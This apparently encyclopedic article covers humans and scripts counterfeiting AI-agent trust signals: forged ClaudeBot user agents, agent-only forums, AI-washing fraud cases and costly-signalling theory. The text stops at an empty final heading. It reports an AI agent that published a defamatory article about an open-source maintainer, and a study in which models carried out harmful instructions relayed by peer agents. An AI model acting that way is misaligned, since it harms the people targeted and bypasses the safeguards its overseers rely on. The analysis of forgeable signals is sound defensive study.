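# Humans posing as AI agents and the counterfeiting of machine trust signals

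## What it means to pose as an AI agent

Posing as an AI agent means deceiving a website, a person or an AI system into accepting one as an AI agent, or as a particular trusted agent. In August 2026, for example, the security company GreyNoise recorded automated scanners that identified themselves as ClaudeBot, the program the AI company Anthropic uses to collect web pages, while asking web servers for files of passwords and access keys. Site owners can write rules that let ClaudeBot in by name, but the name is a line of text that any program can copy. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than 6 million requests of this kind.

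For most of the web's history, programs posed as people because sites welcomed people and tried to keep programs out. Many programs still do. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported billions of requests in a single quarter from programs that run a full browser, many of them closely imitating a human visitor. Most of the roughly 1,500 names that GreyNoise saw coming from the ClaudeBot impostor's software belonged to ordinary browsers. Some receivers now treat a visitor better for being an AI agent, which gives people and simple programs a reason to pose as one.

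### Agents, scripts and signals

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in computing. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have used it in disparate ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and its use of tools. (A language model is an AI system, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in response to text.) For spotting impostors, the useful distinction is between agents and scripts. An AI agent is software in which a language model interprets a task and chooses the actions, such as which page to request or what to buy. A script is an automated program that follows fixed rules, with no language model choosing its actions, such as a scanner that tries the same few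 dozen file names on every server.

A website cannot directly observe whether a visitor is a human, a script or an agent, so Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, define an agent by abilities that an outsider can test. They score a visitor 0 or 1 on each of three abilities, written ⟨x, r, s⟩: taking actions (x), general reasoning (r) and remembering earlier rounds of an exchange (s). An ability counts only if the visitor can exercise it within a time limit, τ. An agent scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. A script scores 0 on at least one ability. For example, a fixed program can act and remember but cannot reason, while a program that only relays text to and from a language model can reason but does not act. A human has all three abilities but is too slow at each, and so scores ⟨0, 0, 0⟩.

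Xu and colleagues accept the odd result that a human with tools good enough to meet the time limit counts as an agent. Their definition is based on what a visitor can do in a given time and doesn't specify who decides how the visitor uses that ability.

A trust signal is anything a receiver observes and uses to decide whether a party is an AI agent, or a trusted AI agent. The receiver is the website, person or AI system that reads the signal and then grants or refuses a privilege, which may be access, speed, exemption from checks, credibility or cooperation. A mimic is a party that sends the signal without having the property the receiver takes it to show. This use of "mimic" follows the social scientist Diego Gambetta. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) restates Gambetta's idea as a game in which a mimic picks signals, hoping that a "dupe" will infer some property the dupe cannot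 observe. The forging cost is what the mimic must spend or risk to send a version of the signal that the receiver accepts. In the ClaudeBot case, the signal is the name, the receiver is the web server, the privilege is passage through a filter, and the hidden property is being Anthropic's program.

### What a website can observe

To load a page, a program sends a web request, a short message to the computer that hosts the site. The request contains the path of the page or file and several header lines about the sender. One of these headers, the user agent string, names the requesting software. Chrome's string includes "Chrome", and the string for Anthropic's crawler includes "ClaudeBot" (a crawler is a program that fetches pages in bulk, for a search engine or an AI company). The term "user agent" is much older than AI agents and covers any software that makes requests for somebody, including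 ordinary browsers. The sender can write anything in this header. The server also receives the network address the request came from, which is harder to fake because the reply has to go back to that address.

Cryptography offers a stronger way to support a claim to a name. A key pair consists of two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software combines it with the private key to produce a signature, another number that matches only that message and key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The public key cannot be used to make new signatures, and if the method is sound, working out the private key from it takes more computing power than anyone has.

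A valid signature on a web request is good evidence that the sender could use the matching private key, but no evidence of what kind of sender it was. An AI agent, a script, a person at a keyboard and a thief with a copy of the key could all produce one. The same is true of API keys, which are simpler and very common. An API key is a secret string that software sends with its requests to show which account it is using.

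A CAPTCHA, by contrast, tests an ability, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Xu and colleagues describe the principle as a problem that is easy for humans and hard for computers, and they trace how these problems stopped being hard for computers as generative models learned to read the distorted text and deep learning solved the picture puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile replaced puzzles with scoring a visitor's behavior for signs of automation. The same progress has increased the number of tasks that a machine can finish in a second or two and a person cannot, such as answering a question about a long and unfamiliar text. These tasks make possible the reverse CAPTCHA, a test designed to admit AI agents and keep humans out.

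### Identity, type and control

Names, signatures and tests are evidence for different claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. An identity claim concerns which operator or named agent is responsible for a request, while a type claim is that the party is an AI agent and not a human or a script. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction and point out that one operator could enrol a human, a script and an agent and obtain identical credentials for all three.

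A control claim is a claim that the AI chose its own words or actions, without a human dictating them. It can be false even when the identity and type claims are true. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), any human with an API key could post there as a registered agent. Suppose the owner of a correctly registered agent writes a post and tells the agent to publish it word for word. The identity claim is true because the account is the registered one and its owner answers for it. The type claim is true because a real agent carried out the task, but the control claim is false. If the owner instead sends the same text directly to the forum with the agent's key, the type claim is also false, yet the forum receives exactly the same post.

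| What happens | Identity claim | Type claim | Control claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registered agent posts on its own initiative | true | true | true |
| Its owner dictates a post to it | true | true | false |
| Its owner posts directly, using its key | true | false | false |
| A password scanner gives its name as ClaudeBot | false | not at issue | not at issue |
| An AI agent uses the name of a more trusted agent | false | true | true |

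The scanner's row has gaps because a crawler's name doesn't indicate that a language model is choosing the pages, and many crawlers are scripts. The name is a claim that a known company is behind the request, and a site owner who trusts it is relying on that identity claim alone.

### Who the mimics are

In the simplest case, a human poses as an agent by acting directly. Quartz recounts how a Wired reporter did this on Moltbook by having ChatGPT explain the terminal commands for registering an agent account, then posting from that account as a human. Humans who must pass a test for machines can try relaying, which means handing the test to someone or something else that can solve it.

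A human can also dictate posts to a real agent, which is harder to catch because the software, the account and the key are all genuine. A timed test doesn't rule this out, because the agent can pass it unaided and take dictation from its owner afterwards. Xu and colleagues may well be right in arguing that a human who takes part in any step of such a test will overrun the limit, and that a language model which completes the whole test alone is by definition an agent.

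Another group consists of scripts, including the ClaudeBot scanners. A script can send each request without a person or a language model, so it suits a mimic who wants to probe a very large number of targets.

Finally, an AI system can pass as a different AI system with a better reputation or greater abilities. Google's Agent2Agent protocol is a standard that lets agents from different makers find and work with one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what it can do. Xu and colleagues observe that neither the protocol nor its registry requires proof of the entries, so a weak or hostile agent can advertise the skills of a strong one. A reverse CAPTCHA would not catch the impostor, because it is an AI agent.

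### How much human control counts as posing

Every AI agent has people behind it who set it up and gave it a task, so the control claim cannot require that no human had any influence. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over its work at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission for something risky, and an observer can only watch. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

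Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Skilful work is therefore poor evidence that an agent acted alone. Their levels of autonomy also describe how developers intend an agent to run, so a user can still dictate a post to an agent designed to work while the user only observes.

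Commentators on Moltbook set very different thresholds. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told the Associated Press that the forum probably held a mixture of text by humans, text by AI, and text by AI on a topic that a human had suggested (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). A passage from MIT Technology Review, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *On Moltbook*, is much stricter. It describes even the posts that bots wrote as "more puppetry than autonomy" because people had set up and prompted the bots. By that standard, no agent could make a true control claim, and the word "posing" would no longer distinguish some accounts from others.

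A dispute from early 2026 shows how much depends on the choice. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it, and an article attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The operator said the agent worked from a standing personality file with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. By the same account, the operator's messages were five or ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and the operator neither ordered the article nor read it before it was published.

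In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece on its own, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human who wrote the article or prompted it by hand in a chat window. As evidence for an agent, he cited research and writing too fast for a person and a continuous 59-hour run of activity. But the operator was anonymous, outsiders had no logs beyond the agent's public actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the personality file could have been made up.

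By Shambaugh's figures, the chance that a human was posing as an AI is 5% if posing requires that no agent existed, and 25% if ordering or approving the article is enough. If writing a personality file counts as control, it is close to certain that a human was posing.

The most workable threshold applies to each message or action individually. A control claim is false if a human dictated the message or picked the action, but remains true if the human wrote only standing instructions, even inflammatory ones. Approving a draft and suggesting a topic fall in between, and whether they make the claim false depends on the privilege at stake. Someone who treats an agent's remarks about its own consciousness as evidence about AI has good reason to care who raised the subject, while a shop that takes an agent's order mostly needs to know who will pay.

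Even a stated threshold is hard for an outside observer to apply. Li inferred human influence from the timing of posts, and 29.9% of the accounts with enough posts to classify fell into an ambiguous middle band. Li also cautions that evidence of human influence is not evidence of bad faith, because the person behind the account may be running a scam but may equally be testing the agent, working openly alongside it or putting on a performance.

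## What a mimic gains by passing as an AI agent

A party that seems to be an AI can get better treatment from investors, individuals and AI systems, as well as from websites. Some investors pay more for a company whose product runs on AI. People sometimes tell a machine what they would keep from another person, and AI systems that choose on someone's behalf tend to favor text written by a language model. These gains vary greatly in size. The largest sums went to companies that, according to US authorities, sold human labor as AI. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people open up more to a machine at all.

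### Access to websites and services

Many sites block automated visitors but keep an allowlist of named programs that may pass. Their owners have a commercial reason, since a shop or newspaper that blocks every crawler can drop out of search results and AI assistants' answers. A listed program may be given access to a page or exempted from a control such as a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests per minute. GreyNoise, which recorded the scanners posing as ClaudeBot, advises site owners to find every place where a user agent string grants access or waives a control.

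How often a forged name works is unknown. GreyNoise saw the requests arrive but has no evidence on whether any server returned a file. The volume of forged requests is also a poor guide to the reward, because forging a name takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if only one site in ten thousand honors it.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, runs more selective schemes. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes two of them: Verified bots, which recognizes registered bots and agents, and Signed agents, which recognizes agent traffic that carries a cryptographic signature. Both rely on an identity claim, so a registered operator could replace the language model with a fixed script and still be recognized.

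Other services offer access designed for agents. Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel serve pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that leaves out the menus and styling of an ordinary web page. Many more services accept requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to use outside tools. Xu and Li's examples include Brave's search engine, the data site Kaggle, payments through Stripe and PayPal, shopping through Shopify, and GitHub.

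Ordinary programs can use these entrances too. They get cleaner data in a predictable format, which is more a convenience than a privilege, and this deceives nobody unless the service meant to exclude them. Moltbook was stricter, a forum where only registered agents were meant to post, and a human who got in gained readers who took the posts as news about AI.

Scripts stand to gain more from agent entrances than humans do, because they avoid the expense of running an agent. An agent uses tokens to read a page and decide what to do next. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token.) A script uses none, so it can send the same submission thousands of times. Each submission takes up queue space and storage, and a person or another agent may then have to read the junk. Xu and Li compare this with the problem that CAPTCHAs addressed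 on the human web, where people's limited time had kept the number of submissions down until scripts removed that limit.

Xu and Li propose that a service ask for evidence that a language model took part in the interaction. The service could set a challenge, study the visitor's behavior, or do both and combine the results into a single score, which they call an AgentScore. Only visitors with a high enough score could then carry out protected operations, such as those that change records or use up limited resources. Xu and Li have built and tested the challenges and the behavioral classifiers, but the admission policy is a proposal.

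If services adopted the challenge, a script would have to call a language model to pass it, and would lose some of the savings that made posing attractive. The script could call the model once and then return to its fixed rules, but Xu and Li want each result to expire and to cover only specified operations, which would force it to call the model again. For now, services mostly grant privileges based on a name, a registration or a correctly formatted request, none of which requires AI to produce.

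### Human labor sold as AI

Investors have paid far more for the appearance of AI than any website gives away. Albert Saniger founded Nate, an online shopping company, in about 2018. The company promised that its app would complete a purchase on any shop's website after a single tap, using AI to choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors, telling them that the app could buy things without human intervention except in certain "edge cases".

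In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed this rate and told staff the figures were a trade secret. The law firm Quinn Emanuel summarizes further allegations in *The First Real Test* (2026), including that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and that the company prioritized investors' own orders so that they would go smoothly.

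If the allegations are true, Nate passed off both people and simple scripts as an AI agent. Saniger had assured investors that the company did not use "dumb bots", but as the 2021 holiday season approached, he allegedly told engineers to build some. A customer's order might then have gone to either one of these scripts or a person in the call center.

Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, has brought a parallel civil case. Both cases were at an early stage in June 2026, when Quinn Emanuel described the matter as the first of its kind to proceed toward trial rather than a settlement. The criminal case had a status conference set for November 5, 2026.

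The SEC settled a similar case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, in January 2025. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) concerns Presto Voice, a product for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Speech recognition software turned a driver's spoken order into text. An off-site worker, often in the Philippines or India, saw the text on a screen and entered the order. Software then converted the confirmation to audio for the driver.

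In September 2022, Presto began deploying the first version that ran on its own technology, and a human had to enter every order. Yet in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, and humans still entered about 70% of its orders.

Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The figure counted orders that restaurant staff had not touched, even if workers abroad had. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered Presto's shares thought the rates meant that no humans had helped at all. The analyst learned otherwise from a filing in November 2023, after the SEC had begun its investigation.

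Presto Voice did contain working AI, which helped make the claim believable. The software picked up the customer's speech and spoke the replies, but a human did the step in between that investors thought the machine was doing. In the terms used for agents, the control claim was false. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, taking into account the company's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares the previous August.

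Builder.ai became a better-known example of fake AI than either of these, but the story that made it famous was wrong. The London company, which sold app development and promoted an AI system called Natasha, entered insolvency in May 2025. News outlets soon reported that 700 engineers in India had been posing as the AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* retracts the claim, which the newsletter had repeated a week earlier. Former employees said that about 15 engineers had built Natasha's code generator, which used the GPT and Claude language models to write code.

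Builder.ai separately sold custom software development, for which it used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries. That workforce is probably where the "700 engineers" figure came from. The Financial Times traced the viral version to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting.

The former engineers had their own reputations to protect, but their account is detailed and fits the product's design. It mainly covers the code generator that Builder.ai announced in December 2023, and covers less of the company's earlier years as Engineer.ai. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Engineer.ai had exaggerated how much of its work AI did, which could be true even if the engineers' account is accurate.

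The known investigations concern money. Builder.ai first estimated its 2024 revenue at $220 million, then cut the figure to about $55 million. Accounting Today's *Builder.ai ex-CFO subpoenaed for auditor communications* reports that US prosecutors sought a former finance chief's communications with auditors and investors in a criminal investigation. They had announced no charges by April 2026, according to Laffaz's *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026). The Indian complaint does not concern claims about AI. It alleges that Sachin Dev Duggal benefited from money siphoned out of Videocon, a bankrupt electronics group. His representative called the charges baseless.

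The Pragmatic Engineer also gives a practical reason to doubt the story of the 700 engineers. A customer who asks an AI for code expects it within minutes, and a hidden programmer would need far longer. The programmer could keep up only by having a language model write the code, and by 2024 it was cheaper for the company to connect the customer directly to the model.

That argument probably applies well beyond Builder.ai. Nate and Presto used people to imitate software that did not yet work. As agents become able to do a job, companies lose the reason to hire humans to imitate them, and this kind of fraud should shift to jobs that agents still do badly. However, a cheap, capable agent doesn't reduce the value of a trusted agent's name, because a new agent, like a human mimic, lacks that reputation.

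Reports that workers have posed as AI companions are weaker evidence. In *AI "Companion Bots" Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, Wilkins describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who worked as a chat operator for the Australian firm New Media Services. Asia earned $0.05 a message, had to type at least 40 words a minute and managed three to five personas at a time. He sometimes took over a conversation that had been running for days and had to continue it without the customer noticing the change.

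Wilkins writes that the customers believed they were talking to a chatbot, but the passages he quotes from Asia's *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025) don't establish that. They describe "multiple fabricated identities" and company-invented profiles, which would equally fit a dating service whose customers thought they were talking to other people. Asia does place the work in "the hidden corners of the AI industry", but this is one worker's testimony. If the customers thought they were talking to a human, they were deceived about that person's identity, and nobody gained anything by passing as AI.

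### What people tell a machine

A human who poses as an AI in conversation may be after information. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues tested whether people are more candid with a computer. In the study, 239 adults had a health-screening interview with an animated character on a screen. The researchers led some to believe that the character was fully automated, and others that a person was controlling it from elsewhere.

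Participants who believed the interviewer was a computer reported being less afraid to disclose things about themselves and trying less hard to make a good impression. They showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The researchers had varied what people believed about the interviewer, so a human operator who claimed to be software could in principle have had the same benefit. The setting favored the effect, though, because health interviews include questions that people find embarrassing, and a machine might relieve the fear of being judged.

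A later experiment put a human in the mimic's position. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people chat online with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. Participants benefited more from talking about feelings than about facts, and this benefit was the same whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

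Other research finds that an AI label can be a disadvantage. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared AI-written replies with human-written ones, and varied which kind recipients thought they were getting. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. A human posing as an AI would therefore be at a disadvantage on both counts, because the replies would be written by a human and labeled as an AI's.

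The penalty can be much larger in sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%, so the incentive in that market is to pass machines off as people.

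These experiments measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. An AI label seems to help when people are afraid of being judged, and to hurt when they want sympathy or are deciding whether to trust a seller. None of these experiments compared all three situations, so this interpretation is tentative. It suggests that people who want a stranger's secrets are the most likely to benefit from posing as a machine. Much of the evidence is also old, and people who now use chatbots daily may have quite different expectations about what happens to the things they type.

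### What AI systems prefer and whom they obey

AI systems increasingly choose between products, papers and job applicants on people's behalf, so their preferences can be worth money too. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues (2024; published in PNAS in 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of items, such as consumer products or scientific papers, where a human had described one item and a language model had described the other. The models mostly chose the item described by a language model.

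Models might prefer machine-written text simply because it is better written. Laurito and colleagues tested this by having humans make the same choices, and the humans favored the machine-written descriptions less strongly than the models did. If human taste is the measure of quality, part of the models' preference is bias, and the researchers warn of discrimination "against humans in general". The comparison is weak because its only human judges were 13 research assistants, who are not a good sample of shoppers or of scientists choosing what to read.

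How someone can exploit the preference depends on whether a model favors machine-written text in general or its own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sorts the results of Laurito and colleagues by which model wrote the text and which model did the choosing, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. On that evidence, a seller could have almost any capable model write the advertisement without knowing which model will read it.

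*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had generated to those written by humans or other models. In its simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written résumés.

Both results may be right, since the tasks differ and a résumé gives a model more of its own phrasing to respond to than a short product description does. The hiring researchers also cut the bias by more than half with simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognize their own writing, which suggests that the bias is more than a shared preference for a certain style.

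The advantage in both studies came from how the models responded to the text itself, not from telling them that an AI wrote it. A job applicant can therefore get the same advantage by pasting in a chatbot's paragraph under their real name, without claiming to be an AI. An AI agent would get no advantage from passing on, unchanged, a letter its owner wrote without AI.

An agent's trust in other agents, by contrast, depends on who appears to have sent the message. In the first version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues gave 17 language models harmful instructions by several routes. Seven models carried out the instruction when it came in a direct prompt, and fourteen did when it came from another agent in the same system. Some models therefore refused a direct request but complied when another agent made the same request.

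In a revised version with 18 models, 17 complied with the direct prompt and all 18 with the peer, so there was almost no room for a difference. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. More importantly for a mimic, the experiment doesn't separate trust in AI from trust in a colleague. The peer was part of a system set up for its agents to cooperate, and a model might reasonably assume that the system's designer had approved the messages inside it. A further test, with a human and an AI in the same position, would be needed to show whether being an AI adds to that trust.

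### Which gains require an AI

A mimic rarely has to provide what the receiver thinks it is rewarding. The table lists what a mimic actually needs to get each privilege.

| Privilege | Standing | What the mimic must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a filter under a crawler's name | granted today | the name, plus a matching network address where the site checks it |
| Recognition as a registered or signed agent | granted today | a registration or a private key |
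| Markdown pages and MCP tools | available today, often to any program | a correctly formatted request and any account the service requires |
| Posting on an agent-only forum | granted today | an API key |
| Operations reserved for language models | proposed | a language model's answer, or behavior that resembles an agent's |
| Investors' money | obtained by Nate and Presto, on the US authorities' account | results that look automated |
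| A person's confidences | disputed | the belief that a machine is listening |
| An AI system's preference for machine-written text | measured in experiments | text from a language model |
| An agent's compliance with a peer | measured on 2025 models | a place inside the system |

A mimic probably needs a language model only for the reserved operations and the preference for machine-written text, and in both cases brief use is enough. A human can have a chatbot write the résumé, and a script can call a model when a challenge arrives. A mimic can gain everything else in the table without AI, although several of the privileges require something that may be harder to get, such as another company's private key.

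Humans have more trouble faking an AI agent's volume of output than any single response. Nate allegedly needed hundreds of contractors and turned to scripts when they could not keep up. A person who wants to publish one forum post or hear one stranger's confession can do all the work alone.

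## When a signal stays honest: the theory of costly signals

Humans and scripts can get many of an AI agent's privileges just by imitating one. A signal can still deserve trust if faking it costs more than the privilege is worth.

Trust is easy when both sides want the same thing. A patient has no reason to lie to a doctor about which knee hurts. Trust is harder when interests conflict, as when every visitor wants to get past a website's filter but the site wants to admit only some. If mimics can send a signal as easily as genuine agents can, they will send it, receivers will learn to ignore it, and genuine agents will lose the privileges it gave them.

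Economists and biologists have studied why this collapse often doesn't happen. They now broadly agree that a signal stays honest when a faker would lose more than they gain by sending it. Biologists also argued for decades over whether honest senders must sacrifice a lot to send it. If they must, any reliable sign of being an AI agent would burden genuine agents as well as mimics.

### A degree as a signal

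The economist Michael Spence published the classic model of costly signaling, set in the job market, in 1973. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) illustrates it with simple numbers. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer can observe how much education a worker has bought, but not the worker's ability. A given amount of education costs a less able worker twice as much as a more able one, perhaps because the less able worker finds studying harder.

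Suppose a degree raises a worker's wage from 1 to 2 because employers assume that people with degrees are more able. If the degree costs a less able worker 1.5, getting it would leave that worker 0.5 worse off. A more able worker pays half as much, 0.75, and comes out 0.25 ahead. Only the more able workers get degrees, so the employers' assumption is correct. With the same cost ratio, this happens whenever the less able worker's cost is between 1 and 2. Below 1, everyone would want a degree, and above 2, nobody would.

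The degree can work as a signal even if it teaches nothing useful, but it has to cost the two types different amounts, and it has to cost the less able worker more than the wage increase. The signal can therefore stop working if employers start to reward it more. If they paid 3 extra for the same degree, the less able workers would be willing to spend 1.5 on it.

Any cost above 1 is also more than honesty requires. Economists call the lowest-cost honest arrangement the Riley equilibrium, after John Riley. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. When Wagner simulated populations of workers and employers who gradually adjusted their behavior, the populations that became fully honest were most likely to settle on the Riley equilibrium.

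### The peacock's handicap

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals are honest because they are costly. In his best-known example, a peahen cannot see a peacock's genetic quality, but a huge tail makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one is probably strong. Zahavi called such a trait a handicap and later extended the idea to all signals. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, quote his summary that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He also came to argue that the waste itself keeps signals honest, which goes well beyond Spence's model.

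The idea was controversial until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version in 1990. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues write that Grafen assumed a male's chance of survival equals his quality raised to the power of his signal's strength. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and tail length as the signal, a male of quality 0.9 has a 90% chance of surviving with a tail of length 1 and an 81% chance with one of length 2. For a male of quality 0.5, the chance drops from 50% to 25%. The longer tail takes away a tenth of the strong male's chance of survival and half of the weak male's. Females respond equally to equal tails, so only strong males gain by growing longer ones.

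Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap". Biologists widely accepted this, and other researchers used the handicap principle to explain human generosity, religious rituals and monumental architecture.

### Whether honest senders have to pay

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model is sound but doesn't support Zahavi's principle. No male in the model wastes anything. Each grows the tail that best balances mating against survival, given his condition, and the tail evolves even though it reduces survival. The signal is honest because a weak male would lose more from a long tail than he would gain.

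A toy example in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows how much the cost of honesty can differ from the cost of lying. An animal may claim any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it claims more. Every animal then reports its true quality at no cost. No real signal has a cost quite like this, but Lachmann and colleagues proved that a smooth version also works, as long as the cost stays low up to the honest level and then rises sharply.

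Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general formula. Take a chick that begs its parents for an amount of food z, and let z* be the amount the parents are willing to give a chick in that condition. The chick gets a benefit B(z) from the food. Begging adds a further term, T, which may be a cost or a bonus. In the simpler version of the model, where benefits and costs add up, T must take this form near z* if begging is to be honest:

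T = D − B′ × (z − z*) − (½B″ + ε) × (z − z*)² + …

Here B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at z*. Adding T to the benefit cancels both of them and leaves the chick's total payoff:

B(z*) + D − ε × (z − z*)² + …

If ε is positive, the chick loses by asking for slightly more or less than z*, so it asks for exactly what the parents want to give. D is what an honest chick loses or gains by begging. It is the same whatever amount the chick asks for, so it doesn't affect the choice. The signal stays honest whether D is a cost, zero or a bonus.

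Számadó and colleagues also found honest signals that were cost-free or even beneficial in models like Grafen's, where survival multiplies mating success and the terms are harder to separate. Earlier models produced costly signals because they also assumed that a stronger signal always has a higher cost and that the lowest-quality sender sends no signal and bears no cost.

Field evidence also fits the handicap principle poorly. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster than others. Researchers have also found that chicks' begging calls cost much less than the theory predicted.

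### An experiment with people

It is hard to vary the cost of an animal's signal without changing anything else. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer made some players senders and others receivers, and secretly assigned each sender high or low quality. The sender chose one of two meaningless symbols. The receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to hand over a resource.

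A sender who got the resource earned 1,200 Hungarian forints (HUF). A receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or withholding it from a low-quality one. The players changed groups and roles every round, for 20 rounds.

The researchers varied two things independently, which gave nine treatments. The first was what a high-quality sender paid for the more expensive, or "strong", symbol: HUF 100, nothing, or minus 100, which was a bonus. If handicaps keep signals honest, only the payment of HUF 100 should have worked. The second was how much more the strong symbol cost than the weak one. The extra cost made a clear difference:

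| Extra cost of the strong symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None for either type | 49% | 48% |
| HUF 1,500 for both types | 56% | 52% |
| HUF 1,500 for low quality, HUF 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

In the last case, a low-quality sender who used the strong symbol paid HUF 1,500 extra for a chance at 1,200, while a high-quality sender paid only 200 extra. The overall price honest senders paid had little effect on honesty, which was 60% when they paid, 57% when the symbol was free and 59% when they got a bonus. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

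The experiment is good evidence that honest signaling can develop without a handicap, but weaker evidence that the honest sender's cost never matters, because HUF 100 either way is small compared with a prize of 1,200. Honesty also fell well short of what the theory predicts. By the last rounds, over 90% of low-quality senders were using the weak symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders had adopted the strong one. Receivers did only modestly better than guessing, even in the most honest condition.

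### What remains of the handicap

Chisausky and colleagues give the best defense of the older view. They distinguish the handicap principle, the claim that all honest signals must be costly when interests conflict, from the handicap hypothesis, the claim that some signals are honest and costly because cheating would cost more. They accept that the principle is false but consider the hypothesis valid.

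Whether honest senders bear a cost depends on how the cost rises. If it jumps at the point where a claim becomes false, honest senders can bear almost none. If it rises smoothly, as it may when an animal has to build the signal from its own body, honest senders bear a cost too. The cost can also be the same for every sender. When begging attracts predators, for example, a hungry chick and a full one run the same risk. Begging can still be honest because food is worth more to the hungry chick, but it has to accept the risk.

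Much of the remaining dispute is about the definition of "handicap". Both camps agree that the potential cost of cheating deters cheats, and that biologists will have to find out by observation how great a cost honest animals usually bear.

Either kind of signal might work for a website. A site could require every visitor to carry out a heavy computation, which would burden genuine agents too. Or it could ask for a cryptographic signature, which takes the owner of the private key almost no effort to produce but may take a thief a great deal. The signature is clearly better if the key is hard to steal.

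### When forging pays

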